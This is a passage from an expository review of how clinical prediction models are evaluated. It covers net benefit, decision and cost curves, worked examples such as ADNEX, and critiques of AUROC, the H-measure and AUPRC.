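The terminology is inconsistent. Millard and colleagues treat relative utility and standardised net benefit as the same measure, but the two are equal only when the threshold is at or above the prevalence. At a threshold of 5%, the running example has a standardised net benefit of 0.66, more than twice its relative utility.

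### The test tradeoff

A gain of 0.050 true positives per patient means the department has to assess 20 patients with the model to gain the equivalent of one extra true positive. This number is the test tradeoff, the reciprocal of the gain in net benefit. *Evaluating a New Marker for Risk Prediction Using the Test Tradeoff* (Baker, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2012) defines it for a new marker as the minimum number of tests that doctors must be willing to trade for one true positive for the marker to be worth adding.

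For the running example, the test tradeoff against the better trivial classifier is 76 at a threshold of 5%, 20 at 10% and 80 at 20%. Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on the burden of assessing each patient. If the model uses only age and a PSA result already in the patient's record, assessing 76 men is very little burden.

The answer changes if the model needs an MRI scan. The 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues gives the example of investigators who would do no more than about 30 scans to find one high-grade cancer, even if the scan were perfect. They therefore count each scan as a loss of 1/30, or 0.033, true positives and subtract this from the model's net benefit. The running example would then be worth using at a threshold of 10% but not at 5%, where its gain is only 0.013.

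### Expected cost and cost curves

Computer scientists usually count losses instead of gains. If a missed event costs B and an unneeded action costs H, the expected cost per patient is:

EC = π × B × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × H × FPR

This equals B × (π − NB), so a higher net benefit means a lower expected cost. With B = 9 and H = 1, the expected cost is 0.45 for the running example and 0.90 for both trivial classifiers.

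Chris Drummond and Robert Holte designed cost curves to show this loss for all combinations of prevalence and costs. Their horizontal axis is the share of the maximum possible cost that would come from missed events:

x = πB/[πB + (1 − π)H] = 1/(1 + m)

The vertical axis is the classifier's expected cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every patient wrong. An operating point in ROC space becomes a straight line on this plot:

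y = (1 − TPR) × x + FPR × (1 − x)

Treating no one gives the line y = x, and treating everyone gives y = 1 − x. A classifier is worth using wherever its line is below both of these. Drummond and Holte call this range of x the classifier's operating range.

The running example's line falls from a height of 0.30 on the left to 0.20 on the right. It lies below the tent from x = 0.27 to x = 0.78, which corresponds to its useful interval of thresholds, 3.1% to 22.9%, at a prevalence of 10%. Unlike that interval, the operating range holds at any prevalence. For example, the clinic with a prevalence of 2% and a threshold of 20% is at x = 0.075, outside the range.

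On this plot, relative utility at each x is the distance from the tent down to the classifier's line, divided by the height of the tent. At x = 0.5, the tent is 0.50 high and the running example's line is at 0.25, so the relative utility is 0.5.

A model that produces risk scores has one line for each cut-off. Drummond and Holte's cost curve follows the lowest line at each point, which assumes that the hospital always knows and uses the best cut-off.

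### When cost curves and decision curves give different readings

Millard and colleagues connect the two displays through a variant, the Brier curve, whose horizontal axis is the decision threshold. It uses that threshold as the cut-off, just as a decision curve does, and scales the costs so that B + H = 2:

BC(t) = 2 × [(1 − t) × π × (1 − TPR) + t × (1 − π) × FPR]

The area under this curve is the Brier score, a common measure of prediction error. Millard and colleagues prove that net benefit follows directly from it:

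NB(t) = π − BC(t)/[2 × (1 − t)]

In the running example, the Brier loss at a threshold of 10% is 0.09, which gives a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.09/1.8 = 0.05. At any given threshold, the prevalence is the same for all policies, so the policy with the highest net benefit also has the lowest Brier loss, and both plots lead to the same decision.

A decision curve and a cost curve can lead to different conclusions about the same model if the decision curve uses the threshold itself as the cut-off and the cost curve uses the best cut-off. In the miscalibrated simulation by Millard and colleagues, setting the cut-off at the 30% threshold gives a net benefit of about −0.07, so treating no one is better than using the model on the decision curve. The best cut-off gives about +0.10, so using the model is better on the cost curve. Each result is correct for the cut-off used. Millard and colleagues recommend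 adding an "upper envelope" to the decision curve, which shows the net benefit the model would have after ideal recalibration.

The displays can also rank models differently when a researcher adds up gains across thresholds. Suppose a hospital needs one model for two equally common decisions, with thresholds of 10% and 60%. Model A's net benefit is higher by 0.010 at the 10% threshold, and model B's is higher by 0.015 at 60%, so B has the higher total net benefit. On the Brier curve, each gap is 2 × (1 − t) times as large. A's loss is therefore lower by 0.018 at 10% and higher by only 0.012 at 60%, which gives A the lower total Brier loss.

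The cause is what each curve assumes about benefit and harm. In a decision curve, the benefit of a true positive is fixed at 1 and the harm of a false positive grows with the threshold. A Brier curve fixes the sum of benefit and harm, so benefit falls as harm rises. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024) point out in *The continuous net benefit* that researchers could also fix the harm at 1. This would not change which model is best at any single threshold, but it would change the area under the curve. In the two-decision example, fixing the harm would favour A by 0.09 to 0.01.

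The right weighting depends on why the thresholds differ. Millard and colleagues consider prostate biopsy in men of different ages. Older men have fewer years of life to gain from finding a cancer and a greater risk of complications, so the benefit falls with age and the harm rises. This is closer to the Brier pattern, although the sum of benefit and harm stays constant only if the fall in one equals the rise in the other. For two osteoporosis drugs, the decision-curve pattern would be right only if the more effective drug's extra benefit exactly offset its extra price.

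These conditions are so restrictive that the unweighted area under a decision curve is hard to interpret as a model's overall value. Researchers still use it. For example, *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) uses the area over all thresholds from 0 to 1 to measure overall decision utility, although no single medical decision has that range of thresholds.

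### A full example: ADNEX

The ADNEX validation by Van Calster and colleagues shows how these measures relate to each other. Before operating on a woman with an ovarian tumour, doctors can use ADNEX to choose between advanced surgery, which suits a malignant tumour, and a more conservative operation. The model's developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The validation study recruited 894 women between 2015 and 2019.

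ADNEX separated malignant from benign tumours well, with an AUROC of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.93). However, 23% more women had malignant tumours than it predicted. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds between 5% and 40% reasonable, and the model had a higher net benefit than both trivial classifiers throughout that range.

At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the results were:

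| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for advanced surgery | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

ADNEX's net benefit is (414 − 164/9)/894 = 0.443. Giving every woman advanced surgery has a net benefit of (434 − 460/9)/894 = 0.428. The gain of 0.014 is equivalent to about one extra true positive for every 69 women assessed, or to sparing 13 of every 100 women an unneeded advanced operation.

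This is a modest gain for a model with an AUROC of 0.91. With a prevalence of 49% and a threshold of 10%, operating on everyone already achieves a net benefit of 0.428 out of a possible 0.485, so a model can add at most 0.057. ADNEX adds a quarter of that, which gives it a relative utility of 0.25. Its standardised net benefit is much higher, at 0.91, mainly because operating on everyone already achieves 0.88 on that scale.

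If a missed malignancy costs 9 and an unneeded advanced operation costs 1, ADNEX has an expected cost of 0.385 per woman at the 10% cut-off, against 0.515 for treating everyone. Van Calster and colleagues found the lowest expected cost, 0.35, at a cut-off of 6%, so miscalibration adds about 0.035 per woman at the 10% cut-off. Using the 6% cut-off while still weighting errors at the 10% threshold would raise net benefit to about 0.447.

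### Estimating net benefit from a sample

A net benefit calculated from 894 women is an estimate of the net benefit in all the women for whom the model might be used. Researchers usually measure the uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw 894 women at random from the sample, with replacement, recalculate the result, and repeat this many times. Van Calster and colleagues used 1,000 such samples and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval for each measure.

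A model's gain should be judged by the confidence interval for the difference in net benefit between the model and the better trivial classifier. Some researchers instead check whether the model's own interval overlaps the line for treating everyone, but this doesn't account for the two net benefits rising and falling together. For example, both are lower in a bootstrap sample that happens to include fewer patients with cancer. For ADNEX at a 10% threshold, a large-sample approximation from the four counts puts the gain over treating everyone between 0.004 and 0.025, or one extra true positive per 40 to 260 women.

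Testing a model on the data used to build it also makes the model look better than it is, and using more bootstrap samples does not correct this error. According to the 2008 paper by Vickers and colleagues, a model fitted to 500 patients with 20 random numbers as predictors typically has an AUROC of about 0.70 in those patients, although it would do no better than chance in new ones. The same error inflates net benefit.

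They measured this optimism by repeatedly drawing small samples from their 740 men and refitting the biopsy model. The full data set gave a net benefit of 0.117 at a threshold of 25%. Samples with 20 cancers gave an average of 0.130, and samples with 100 gave 0.122. The best correction overall was repeated tenfold cross-validation, which splits the patients into ten groups and predicts each group's risks with a model fitted to the other nine. It lowered the averages to 0.110 with 20 cancers and 0.117 with 100. Estimates from single small samples remained unreliable even after correction. With 20 cancers, 90% of the corrected values fell between 0.053 and 0.171.

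### The dispute over significance tests

Researchers disagree about whether a model's gain should have to be statistically significant. In *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue against requiring significance, because a doctor has to choose some policy and the best choice is the one with the highest expected utility, however weak the evidence. Similarly, someone who has to catch a train should take a bus that arrives in time on 70% of days over one that does so on 67%, even if the difference is not statistically significant.

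They illustrate the problem with requiring statistical significance using a hypothetical biopsy model that has an AUROC of 0.76 and almost perfect calibration. In a validation study of 600 men with a prevalence of 25%, its net benefit at a 10% threshold is 0.167, against 0.157 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to nine fewer biopsies per 100 men, but its p-value is 0.058. Showing a significant gain at a threshold of 7.5% would take about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably not be enough.

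Others want the uncertainty in net benefit reported. Kerr, Marsh and Janes argued in a 2019 editorial that policy makers need some measure of this uncertainty, and that it matters more where the current policy is to treat no one. Hoessly advises researchers to draw bootstrap bands around decision curves. Vickers and colleagues had suggested in 2008 that doctors might want to be fairly sure a model will not make outcomes worse before they abandon an accepted practice.

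Choosing the option with the highest estimated net benefit is sound if net benefit includes every consequence of the choice. It usually omits the cost of installing a model and training staff to use it, which a hospital can avoid by waiting. A small, uncertain gain is therefore a better reason to keep a model already in use than to adopt one. This omission is a reason to subtract those costs from the gain, which a significance test does not do.

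The 2023 paper accepts that uncertainty can justify more research. It suggests still using the model for now if the interval includes a substantial loss, but also collecting more validation data. It also suggests reporting the probability that the model is the best available policy. A probability just above 0.5 would mean that the model is more likely than not to be the best, but that considerable doubt remains.

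### The value of more data

Value-of-information analysis estimates how much net benefit a further study could add. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the expected value of perfect information as the net benefit a hospital can expect to lose because it is uncertain whether the model is better than the alternatives.

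Suppose that treating everyone is better than treating no one. Suppose also that, given the evidence, there is a 60% chance that a model's net benefit is 0.03 higher than that of treating everyone and a 40% chance that it is 0.02 lower. The expected gain from using the model is 0.6 × 0.03 − 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.010, so the hospital should use it. If the hospital knew which case was true, it would use the model only when its net benefit was higher, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018. The difference of 0.008, or eight true positives per 1,000 patients, is the expected value of perfect information. No validation study can have a higher expected value than this.

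A real study removes only part of the uncertainty. In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024), Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues therefore calculate the expected gain in net benefit from a validation study of a given size. Researchers can use this to decide how many patients to recruit. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) applies the same reasoning to model development, where the model's coefficients are uncertain. If knowing the true coefficients would add a lot of net benefit, the developers should improve the model before anyone validates it elsewhere.

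## Why a higher AUROC can go with a less useful model

Researchers in health care judge prediction models mainly by AUROC. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to identify the measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health, 78.8% of the papers with a binary classifier reported AUROC, 33.6% reported accuracy and 27.7% reported AUPRC. No other measure on the list, which included net benefit, reached 25%. Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness. A stronger language model produced the same pattern, but people checked only a handful of papers, so the percentages are approximate.

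The less useful of two models can have the higher AUROC, and it can even be worse than using no model. Someone who sees only the AUROCs will probably choose it.

### An average over all false positive rates

The AUROC is the average height of the ROC curve. It is therefore a model's average sensitivity when every false positive rate from 0 to 1 counts equally (Hand, 2009, *Measuring classifier performance*).

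Many of those false positive rates may be too high for any classifier to be useful. When the threshold is above the prevalence, the useful region ends at a false positive rate of 1/m, which in the running example is 44% at a threshold of 20%. Joining the example's three cut-offs and the two corners with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.81, and about two-thirds of that area lies at false positive rates above 44%.

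When the threshold is below the prevalence, the irrelevant part of the plot is at the bottom, because no classifier with a sensitivity below 1 − m can beat treating everyone. In the running example, 1 − m is 53% at a threshold of 5%.

AUROC does not depend on the prevalence or the threshold, so it cannot reflect either limit. The ROC curve of a yes-or-no test consists of two straight lines that meet at its operating point, and the area under it is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. With its original cut-off, the running example has an AUROC of 0.75 at both 10% and 2% prevalence, although its PPV falls from 22.9% to 5.2%.

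AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every probability from ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, by 100. The patients would stay in the same order, so AUROC would still be 0.91. But no woman would have an estimated risk above 1%, so doctors using a 10% threshold would recommend advanced surgery to no one. Net benefit would fall from 0.443 to 0, below the 0.428 achieved by giving every woman advanced surgery.

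### Two tests in the wrong order

Suppose that 2,000 patients face a decision and 100 of them (5%) have the event. Test A flags 90 of the 100 patients with the event and 570 of the 1,900 without it, which puts it at (0.30, 0.90) in ROC space. Test B flags 50 and 95, which puts it at (0.05, 0.50). Test A has an AUROC of 0.80 and test B has an AUROC of 0.725. The table shows their net benefit:

| Threshold | Slope m | Test A | Test B | Treat all | Treat none | Best policy |
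|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.39 | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0 | Test A |
| 5% | 1 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0 | 0 | Test A |
| 10% | 2.11 | 0.013 | 0.020 | −0.056 | 0 | Test B |
| 20% | 4.75 | −0.026 | 0.013 | −0.188 | 0 | Test B |

At a threshold of 20%, four false positives count as much as one true positive. Test A's 570 false positives outweigh its 90 true positives, so treating no one is better than using it. Test B's 95 false positives cancel only about 24 of its 50 true positives, so using it is better than treating no one. At a threshold of 2%, false positives matter so little that test B is worse than treating everyone, because it misses 50 patients. Test A misses only ten and is better than treating everyone.

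Test A is useful at thresholds from 0.7% to 13.6%, and test B at thresholds from 2.7% to 34.5%. Test A has the higher net benefit below 7.8%, and test B has the higher net benefit above it. For a yes-or-no test, AUROC increases with the Youden index, so it ranks tests in the same order as net benefit does when the threshold equals the prevalence. The prevalence here is 5%, so test A has the higher AUROC, but test B is better for a doctor whose threshold is 20%.

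If one model's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, that model is at least as good at any prevalence and threshold, provided each model uses its best cut-off, so AUROC ranks the two correctly. But the curves of tests A and B cross at a false positive rate of about 19%. According to Hand, crossing is common because developers improve models in small steps and so tend to compare similar models. Hand cites a 1998 comparison of classifiers on ten data sets, in which Provost and colleagues found that a single classifier had the highest curve throughout on only one.

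### Hand's critique

Hand argues that AUROC has a more serious fault than its failure to deal with crossing curves. The argument starts with researchers who must evaluate a model before they know which threshold doctors will use. They could calculate the model's loss at each threshold, using the best cut-off for that threshold, and then average the losses, weighted by how likely each threshold is. The loss is the expected cost per patient defined earlier, with benefit and harm scaled so that B + H = 1.

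Hand proved that AUROC amounts to an average of this kind. Suppose that each score is converted into the event rate among patients with that score. If the weight given to each threshold is the share of patients whose converted score equals it, then:

Average loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC)

For an ROC curve with dents, the formula uses the area under the convex hull instead.

The weights in this average come from the model's own scores. Test A puts 33% of patients in a group with an event rate of 13.6% and 67% in a group with an event rate of 0.7%. Its AUROC therefore corresponds to an average loss with 33% of the weight on a threshold of 13.6% and 67% on 0.7%. For test B, 7% of the weight is on a threshold of 34.5% and 93% is on 2.7%. But both tests are for the same patients and the same treatment, so the thresholds that doctors might use are the same. Hand compares this to measuring one person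 in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers to decide who is taller.

These thresholds are also the ends of each test's useful interval, so for a yes-or-no test, AUROC is an average of losses at the two thresholds where the test stops being worth using.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, show that the problem does not depend on costs. Even when they average the proportion of patients classified correctly instead of the loss, the weights that produce AUROC vary from one classifier to another.

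### The H-measure

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, applies the same weights to every classifier. Researchers who know something about the likely costs should choose the weights themselves. For everyone else, Hand proposes a default, the Beta(2,2) distribution, with density 6t(1 − t) at threshold t. This density is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Hand rejected equal weights because they would make extreme cost ratios as likely as moderate ones.

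The H-measure compares the model's average loss with that of a model whose scores are random:

H = 1 − (average loss of the model)/(average loss with random scores)

With random scores, the best cut-off at every threshold flags either everyone or no one. H is therefore the model's average gain over the better of these two options, divided by the average gain of perfect prediction. This makes it closely related to relative utility.

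With the default weights and a prevalence of 5%, H is about 0.03 for test A and 0.09 for test B, which reverses their ranking by AUROC. Both values are low because 73% of the weight is on thresholds above 34.5%, where neither test is useful. The default weights suit few medical decisions. Less than 10% of the weight is on thresholds between 5% and 20%, the range the urologist in an earlier example considered reasonable for prostate biopsy.

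Hand acknowledges that the default distribution is partly arbitrary, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes a different one for unbalanced data. A fixed distribution makes comparisons between classifiers consistent, but someone still has to decide which thresholds matter.

### The reply: how people choose cut-offs

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that AUROC is inconsistent only if users always choose the best cut-off. They find this assumption too optimistic because users may know nothing about ROC curves, and the best cut-off in one data set may not be best in the next.

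They replace it with a different assumption. The user picks a patient at random from the data and takes that patient's score as the cut-off. Separately, the balance of costs and prevalence is drawn at random from all positions on the horizontal axis of a cost curve, with equal probability. On the scale of that plot, the expected cost is then:

Expected cost = 1/4 + (1 − AUROC)/2

Both random choices follow the same rule for every model, so AUROC is a consistent measure of performance under this assumption.

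The reply is mathematically correct, but it describes a strange way to use a model. A doctor who would do 20 biopsies to find one cancer and a doctor who would do only two would choose their cut-offs in the same way, without considering the threshold. Even a perfect model would then have an expected cost of 1/4. A hospital with no model could match that by always choosing the better trivial classifier, because the tent on the cost-curve plot has an average height of 1/4. Any model with an AUROC below 1, used this way, would do worse than that hospital.

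Flach and colleagues also show that the H-measure is a rescaled area under the cost curve, except that it uses Beta(2,2) weights instead of equal ones and averages over costs alone instead of over costs and prevalence combined. Averaging over costs alone makes H depend on prevalence. Hand considers this necessary because the loss depends on how many patients have the event, while Flach and colleagues see no need for it. Hand's choice is better for a hospital that knows its prevalence, because prevalence helps determine which classifiers are useful there.

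AUROC makes more sense when a hospital flags a fixed share of its patients, for instance because it has few intensive-care beds. The cut-off then depends on the model, because it must be set to flag that share. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUROC is consistent in this setting, but only if we assume that every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, an assumption they call "seldom if ever appropriate".

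### A higher ceiling but not a higher floor

A higher AUROC does make a higher utility possible. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* proves limits on the area under the net benefit curve for a given AUROC, with both areas calculated on a fixed grid of thresholds. The upper limit rises with AUROC, but the lower limit does not depend on it.

Suppose half of the patients have the event and the grid contains thresholds of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. For AUROCs of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the theorem gives upper limits of 0.315, 0.395 and 0.5, respectively. The lower limit is −0.54 in all three cases.

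A model can rank patients correctly and still put some on the wrong side of the treatment threshold. For example, a model that ranks every patient with the event above every patient without it has an AUROC of 1, even if it gives all of them an estimated risk above 20%. At a prevalence of 5%, a doctor who used a 20% threshold would treat everyone, for a net benefit of −0.188. The best cut-off on the same scores would achieve 0.05, the highest net benefit possible at that prevalence.

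The theorem also implies that a large area under the net benefit curve guarantees a minimum AUROC. A low AUROC therefore rules out high utility across the whole range of thresholds, but a model with one can still provide a gain at the threshold a doctor uses. Suppose another test, applied to the patients in the two-test example, flags ten of the 100 with the event and none of the other 1,900. Its AUROC is 0.55, but it beats both treating everyone and treating no one at every threshold above 4.5%, because everyone it flags has the event. The gain over treating no one is small, at five true positives per 1,000 patients.

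### Partial AUROC

Some researchers calculate a partial AUROC, the area under only part of the curve, to exclude operating points that no one would use. In the 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues argue that evaluating models on the whole area is misleading. They recommend selecting models by local AUROC or average net benefit, both calculated over the range of thresholds that doctors would consider.

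Measuring the area under only the useful region of the ROC curve can correct the ranking. At a threshold of 20% in the two-test example, that region ends at a false positive rate of 21%. Average sensitivity up to that point is 32% for test A and 47% for test B, so test B now ranks first. But finding the 21% limit requires the prevalence and the threshold, and a researcher who has both can calculate net benefit directly.

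Researchers often set the limits another way, for example by requiring a sensitivity of at least 90%. Van Calster and colleagues object that this has no basis in decision theory. Depending on specificity and prevalence, reaching 90% sensitivity could need very different decision thresholds, including some that no doctor would accept.

Flores and colleagues show that a combination of partial areas can be read as an average loss if the model is well calibrated. But the weights in that average still come from the patients' scores, so Hand's objection applies too. If no patient has a score in the chosen range, there is nothing to average. Flores and colleagues recommend averaging the loss over an explicit range of thresholds instead.

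### The case for reporting AUROC

Despite these problems, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) consider AUROC essential to report. Their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*), is the published version of the guidance that contains the ADNEX analysis. They wrote it for STRATOS, an initiative that develops guidance on analysing observational studies.

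They see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". It measures discrimination, or how well a model separates patients with the event from those without it, which was never meant to include the costs of errors. They also reject the common claim that AUROC is unsuitable for rare events. How rare an event is depends on the population, while the relative cost of errors depends on the decision, and neither determines the other. They agree that no AUROC value is enough to show that a model is useful, whether the event is rare or common.

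The guidance assesses 32 performance measures against two criteria:

- **The measure should be proper.** On average, no model should score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. AUROC is "semi-proper", because the correct probabilities achieve the best expected value but so does any other set of scores that ranks patients in the same order.
- **The measure should have a clear focus.** It should describe either purely statistical performance or the value of decisions. If it describes decisions, it should take proper account of the costs of errors.

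Seventeen measures, including AUROC and net benefit, are proper and have a clear focus. Twelve have a clear focus but are improper. Two, partial AUROC and AUPRC, are proper but lack a clear focus because they mix discrimination with an indirect judgement about how harmful each type of error is. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one cut-off, meets neither criterion.

All measures based on classifications at a single cut-off, such as accuracy and the Youden index, are improper at most of the thresholds that matter in medicine. A threshold implies a ratio of harm to benefit, and these measures do not use that ratio. This is why ADNEX's accuracy at the 10% cut-off fell after the researchers corrected its probabilities.

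The guidance recommends that every validation study report four things:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the estimated probabilities for patients with and without the event

AUROC and the calibration plot help explain a disappointing net benefit. If AUROC is low, the developers may need better predictors. If AUROC is high but the probabilities are wrong, as when ADNEX's probabilities are divided by 100, recalibration could be enough. On this view, the mistake in the two-test example is to treat test A's higher AUROC as a reason to use it. The guidance and the critics of AUROC agree that this is a mistake, but they disagree about whether a measure that readers so often use this way should come first on the list.

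### Can ROC analysis inform a clinical decision?

In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), the economist Charles Manski rejects ROC analysis altogether, saying he knows of no use of the ROC curve that "coherently informs clinical decisions". Like Van Calster and colleagues, he prefers PPV and NPV because a doctor knows the test result but not whether the patient has the illness. He goes further than they do, however, and considers sensitivity and specificity irrelevant to treatment.

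The expected utility formula supports part of this argument. It includes sensitivity and the false positive rate, but it also depends on the prevalence and the ratio of harm to benefit. Without those two, we cannot tell even whether a classifier is better than treating no one, so neither an ROC curve nor the area under it can show on its own whether a model is worth using.

The claim is too strong if a hospital also knows the prevalence and the threshold. The iso-utility line then shows whether an operating point is useful and which cut-off on the curve is best. This gives the same answer as comparing PPV and 1 − NPV with the threshold. Manski acknowledges that Bayes' theorem converts sensitivity and specificity into predictive values if the prevalence is known.

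The disagreement is partly about which decision the analysis is meant to inform. A doctor who knows a patient's risk accurately only needs to compare it with the treatment threshold, and an ROC curve adds nothing. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model, or where to set its cut-off, has to add up the consequences for all its patients, and the true and false positive rates are a convenient way to do this. A single operating point is less informative if the threshold varies between patients, as it does in Manski's formulation.

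Manski's practical warning, which is harder to answer, is that researchers often measure sensitivity and specificity in special groups whose true illness status they can establish, and then assume the same rates apply elsewhere. Even if the rates do apply, a hospital is often uncertain of the prevalence among the patients it will treat. At a threshold of 20%, test A is better than treating no one only if more than 7.7% of patients have the event. A hospital that does not know whether its prevalence is 5% or 10% cannot tell whether to use the test, and the AUROC is 0.80 at either prevalence.

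## What AUPRC shows and hides about usefulness

A test with a high AUROC can still have a low PPV if few patients have the event. Many researchers therefore report AUPRC for rare events, since precision is another name for PPV. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC accounts for prevalence, but it does not account for the decision threshold, so it can also rank a useless test above a useful one.

### The argument from rare events

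Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compare two data sets of 20 cases each, one with ten positives and the other with five. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% flags ten cases in the first set, six of them correctly, and nine in the second, three of them correctly. Precision falls from 60% to 33%, while sensitivity, specificity and accuracy stay the same. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that people misinterpret specificity when they read ROC plots for rare events, and that precision shows directly what fraction of flagged cases are real.

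*Between a ROC and a Hard Place* (Lendrem, Lendrem and colleagues, 2018) describes a blood test for food allergy with a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 92% and an AUROC of 0.99. About 6% of people in the UK have the allergy, and at that prevalence 56% of positive results are false.

The test is still better than treating everyone or no one at any threshold between 0.2% and 44%, because only 0.2% of people who test negative have the allergy and its PPV is 44%. Lendrem and colleagues point out that a false alarm may only lead to another test, while a missed diagnosis may be fatal.

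Researchers disagree about which measure to use when an event is rare. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* uses AUPRC as its main measure because few of the hospital patients deteriorated. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* gives its unbalanced data as the reason for using AUROC.

### The same ROC curve at different prevalences

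Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, writes precision in terms of the two ROC rates and the prevalence:

Precision = π × TPR/[π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The precision-recall curve always ends at a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, because that point represents treating everyone. Random scores have an expected precision equal to the prevalence at every recall, so the prevalence is also the no-skill baseline for AUPRC.

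The table compares three hospitals at the running example's three cut-offs and when everyone is flagged. Average precision adds up the precision at each cut-off multiplied by the recall gained since the previous, stricter one.

| Prevalence | Precision at (0.30, 0.80) | Average precision | Average precision divided by prevalence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2% | 0.07 | 3.4 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 22.9% | 0.28 | 2.8 | 0.81 |
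| 50% | 72.7% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.81 |

The model separates patients equally well in all three hospitals. Someone who compared the average precisions of 0.07 and 0.75 without knowing the prevalences would think it separated them better in the hospital with 0.75.

Dividing AUPRC by the prevalence does not make it comparable across prevalences. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tried subtracting the baseline, dividing by it and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. None of these worked, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each model's curve. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports average precision divided by prevalence as an "enrichment ratio". This ratio describes the gain over random scores for one complication,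 but it does not fairly compare a rare complication with a common one.

Another approach is to recalculate precision at a common prevalence, as *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* does before comparing groups of patients. Flach and Kull proposed rescaling both axes into a "precision-recall-gain" curve. The software toolbox *meval* (2025) includes the area under this curve but warns that the area is often undefined in small samples with few events.

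### The useful region on the precision-recall plot

A classifier beats treating no one if its PPV is above t, which means its point on the precision-recall plot lies above the horizontal line at height t.

To beat treat-all, the event rate among unflagged patients must be below t. Let r be recall. As a share of all patients, those with the event whom the classifier misses are π(1 − r), and those it flags are πr/precision. The condition is therefore:

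π(1 − r) < t × (1 − πr/precision)

Solving for precision gives:

Precision > r × π × t/[t − π(1 − r)]

This is possible only if the denominator is positive, which means r > 1 − t/π. At or below that recall, missed patients make up at least a share t of the whole population, so they make up more than a share t of the smaller unflagged group.

With a prevalence of 10% and a threshold of 5%, a model needs a recall above 53% to be better than treating everyone, even with 100% precision. This is the same limit as on the ROC plot. At a recall of 80%, precision must exceed 13.3%, which the running example does with a precision of 22.9%.

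The other two cut-offs show how the conditions pull in opposite directions:

| Cut-off | Recall | Precision | Precision needed to beat treat-all at t = 5% | Useful at t = 5%? | Useful at t = 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 35.7% | Impossible | No | Yes |
| Original | 80% | 22.9% | 13.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Lenient | 96% | 15.1% | 10.4% | Yes | No |

The strict cut-off has the highest precision, but at a threshold of 5% it is worse than biopsying everyone because it misses half of the cancers. At a threshold of 20%, biopsying no one is the better default, so the precision of a useful cut-off only has to exceed 20%. Every point above the no-skill baseline represents a useful classifier only if the threshold equals the prevalence, because both boundaries then coincide with that baseline.

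A single point also gives the size of the gain over treating no one:

NB = π × r × (precision − t)/[precision × (1 − t)]

For the running example at a threshold of 10%, this is again 0.050. So if we know the prevalence and the threshold, one point on the curve is enough to decide whether a classifier is useful.

### What the area leaves out

The area under the precision-recall curve is calculated without choosing a decision threshold, so it doesn't account for the ratio of harm to benefit. It averages precision over every recall from 0 to 1, including points on both sides of the boundaries. In the running example, about two-thirds of the average precision comes from recalls below 53%, where no classifier can beat treat-all at a threshold of 5%.

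Of the two tests from the previous section, test A finds more of the patients with the event and has the higher AUROC. Test B has the higher precision and the higher average precision (0.20, against 0.13 for test A). At a threshold of 20%, choosing by AUPRC gives the right test, and test A is worse than treating no one. At a threshold of 2%, choosing by AUROC gives the right test, and test B is worse than treating everyone. The event is equally rare in both cases, so a hospital cannot use its rarity to decide between AUROC and AUPRC.

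AUROC and AUPRC can rank two models differently only when the models' curves cross. Sameni shows that if one model's curve is higher everywhere on either the ROC or the precision-recall plot, its curve is also higher everywhere on the other.

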